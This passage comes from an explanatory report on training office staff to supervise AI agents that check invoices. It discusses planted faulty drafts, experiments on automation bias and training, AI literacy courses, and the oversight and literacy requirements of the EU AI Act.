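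A cheaper scheme would add ten deliberately faulty drafts to the agent's 200. If the agent gets six of its own drafts wrong, the share of faulty drafts rises from 3% (6 of 200) to 7.6% (16 of 210). The next table shows two possible results for the clerk in the earlier example, who starts out catching 45% of errors and wrongly stopping 5% of good drafts.

| Effect of the planted drafts | Real errors caught, out of 6 | Good drafts stopped, out of 194 |
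|---|---|---|
| No planted drafts | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| The clerk objects more readily | 4.2 | 30.8 |
| The clerk searches better | 3.2 | 9.7 |

The middle row uses the threshold formula from the discussion of rare errors. It assumes that the clerk lowers the threshold as far as the higher share of errors justifies, which real people may not do. The bottom row uses the gain of about eight percentage points that Becker and colleagues found for a frequently planted letter in their last experiment, with no extra false alarms.

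Checking the planted drafts takes only ten minutes. If the clerk becomes readier to object, however, he or she would stop 21 more good drafts each day. Sorting these out at five minutes each would take an hour and three-quarters, in return for catching 1.5 more errors. An office should therefore track false alarms from the day it starts planting errors, because the detection rate alone would make the scheme look successful whether or not the clerk had become readier to object.

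The software must stop a planted payment from going out if the clerk approves it, and should then show the clerk what was wrong. The planted errors should include every kind that would be expensive to miss, and the agent's past mistakes are probably the best source. Staff should know about the scheme. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets, reasoning that a clinic could not deceive its radiologists, and the participants still found more targets.

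Planting ten drafts a day also measures performance better than an occasional test. After four weeks, the clerk would have faced 200 planted errors, enough to measure a detection rate of 45% to within about seven percentage points. With only 36 planted errors, the margin would be about 16 points. It would be wider for any single kind of error, so a manager could conclude little if a clerk missed three out of five changed bank details.

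Chen and Howe compared planted targets with using a second reader. Under double reading, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. Under the alternative, one person searched each image, the time saved went to searching for planted targets, and reviewers checked what that person reported. The planted targets raised both detections and false alarms, but they found no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell targets from harmless shapes. In the first of the two experiments, people given planted targets also took 23 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 14 seconds under double reading. On this evidence, planted errors can't replace a second reader for the riskiest payments.

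### Practice with an aid that fails

Planted errors train people on the work itself. Trainers can also let people see the machine fail before they rely on it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people operate a simulated industrial process with an automatic system that raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault when something went wrong. During training, some participants saw the system miss faults, while the others were only told that it might fail.

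Those who had experienced the misses later relied less on the alarm and overlooked fewer of the faults it failed to report. But they checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and were no less likely to act on a wrong one.

For a clerk, a missed alarm would be an agent failing to mention a missing delivery. A wrong diagnosis would be an agent reporting a mismatch but giving the wrong reason, such as a part-delivery when the supplier has sent the invoice twice. Practice with the first kind of failure might not protect the clerk against the second. The experiment was small and did not involve an AI agent, but its result fits the finding that planted targets help people spot only similar ones. It also qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that training cannot prevent automation bias, since experience of failure reduced one of the two kinds of error they include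 in that bias.

Training cannot cover every way an agent might fail, so it may also help to teach trainees what correct work looks like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted item instead of weapons. They could then search simulated luggage effectively by noticing what did not belong. A new clerk could study many correct sets of orders, delivery notes and invoices. This would work better for standard documents than for contracts, where an unusual clause may be correct.

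### Courses about AI

Trials that train office staff to supervise agents are hard to find. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several earlier experiments that added something to the AI's output, such as a warning or an explanation. It also lists one that trained consultants to write prompts, which is a different skill from checking the result.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a more general kind of AI education, in which people played the part of a language model being trained. They scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale (55.2 against 51.4), with clear gains in understanding data and how AI works. They did not score significantly higher on the items about detecting AI, recognising its attempts to persuade or dealing with its influence. The course therefore raised the overall literacy score without a clear gain in the parts closest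 to checking an AI's work. The scale did not test whether people could find a mistake in that work, so the study can't rule out a benefit there.

The coding experiment may be more relevant, because people practised on the work itself and fixed more silent errors after seeing how they had done in the first round.

### What EU law requires

Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's 2024 AI Act has required organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of AI literacy.

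Article 14 requires suppliers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires employers who use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An agent that matches invoices would not normally be high-risk, but one that screens job applicants generally would.

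The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for both articles. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. It also proposed replacing the employer's duty under Article 4 with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. Employers should check the current text of the Act before relying on the original dates or the original wording of Article 4.

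A course can plausibly teach people what an AI system is for, where its limits lie and how to stop it, but the evidence gives less reason to expect that it will make them good at catching errors. Telling people about automation bias may satisfy the wording on awareness, but in the process-control experiment, people who had only been told that the system might fail overlooked more faults than those who had seen it fail. A certificate of attendance is also poor evidence of competence, since the annual security course seemed to make little difference at the hospital. An employer could get better evidence by recording how many realistic planted errors each supervisor catches and how many correct results they reject. It could then give anyone who does badly more practice before they supervise the agent again.
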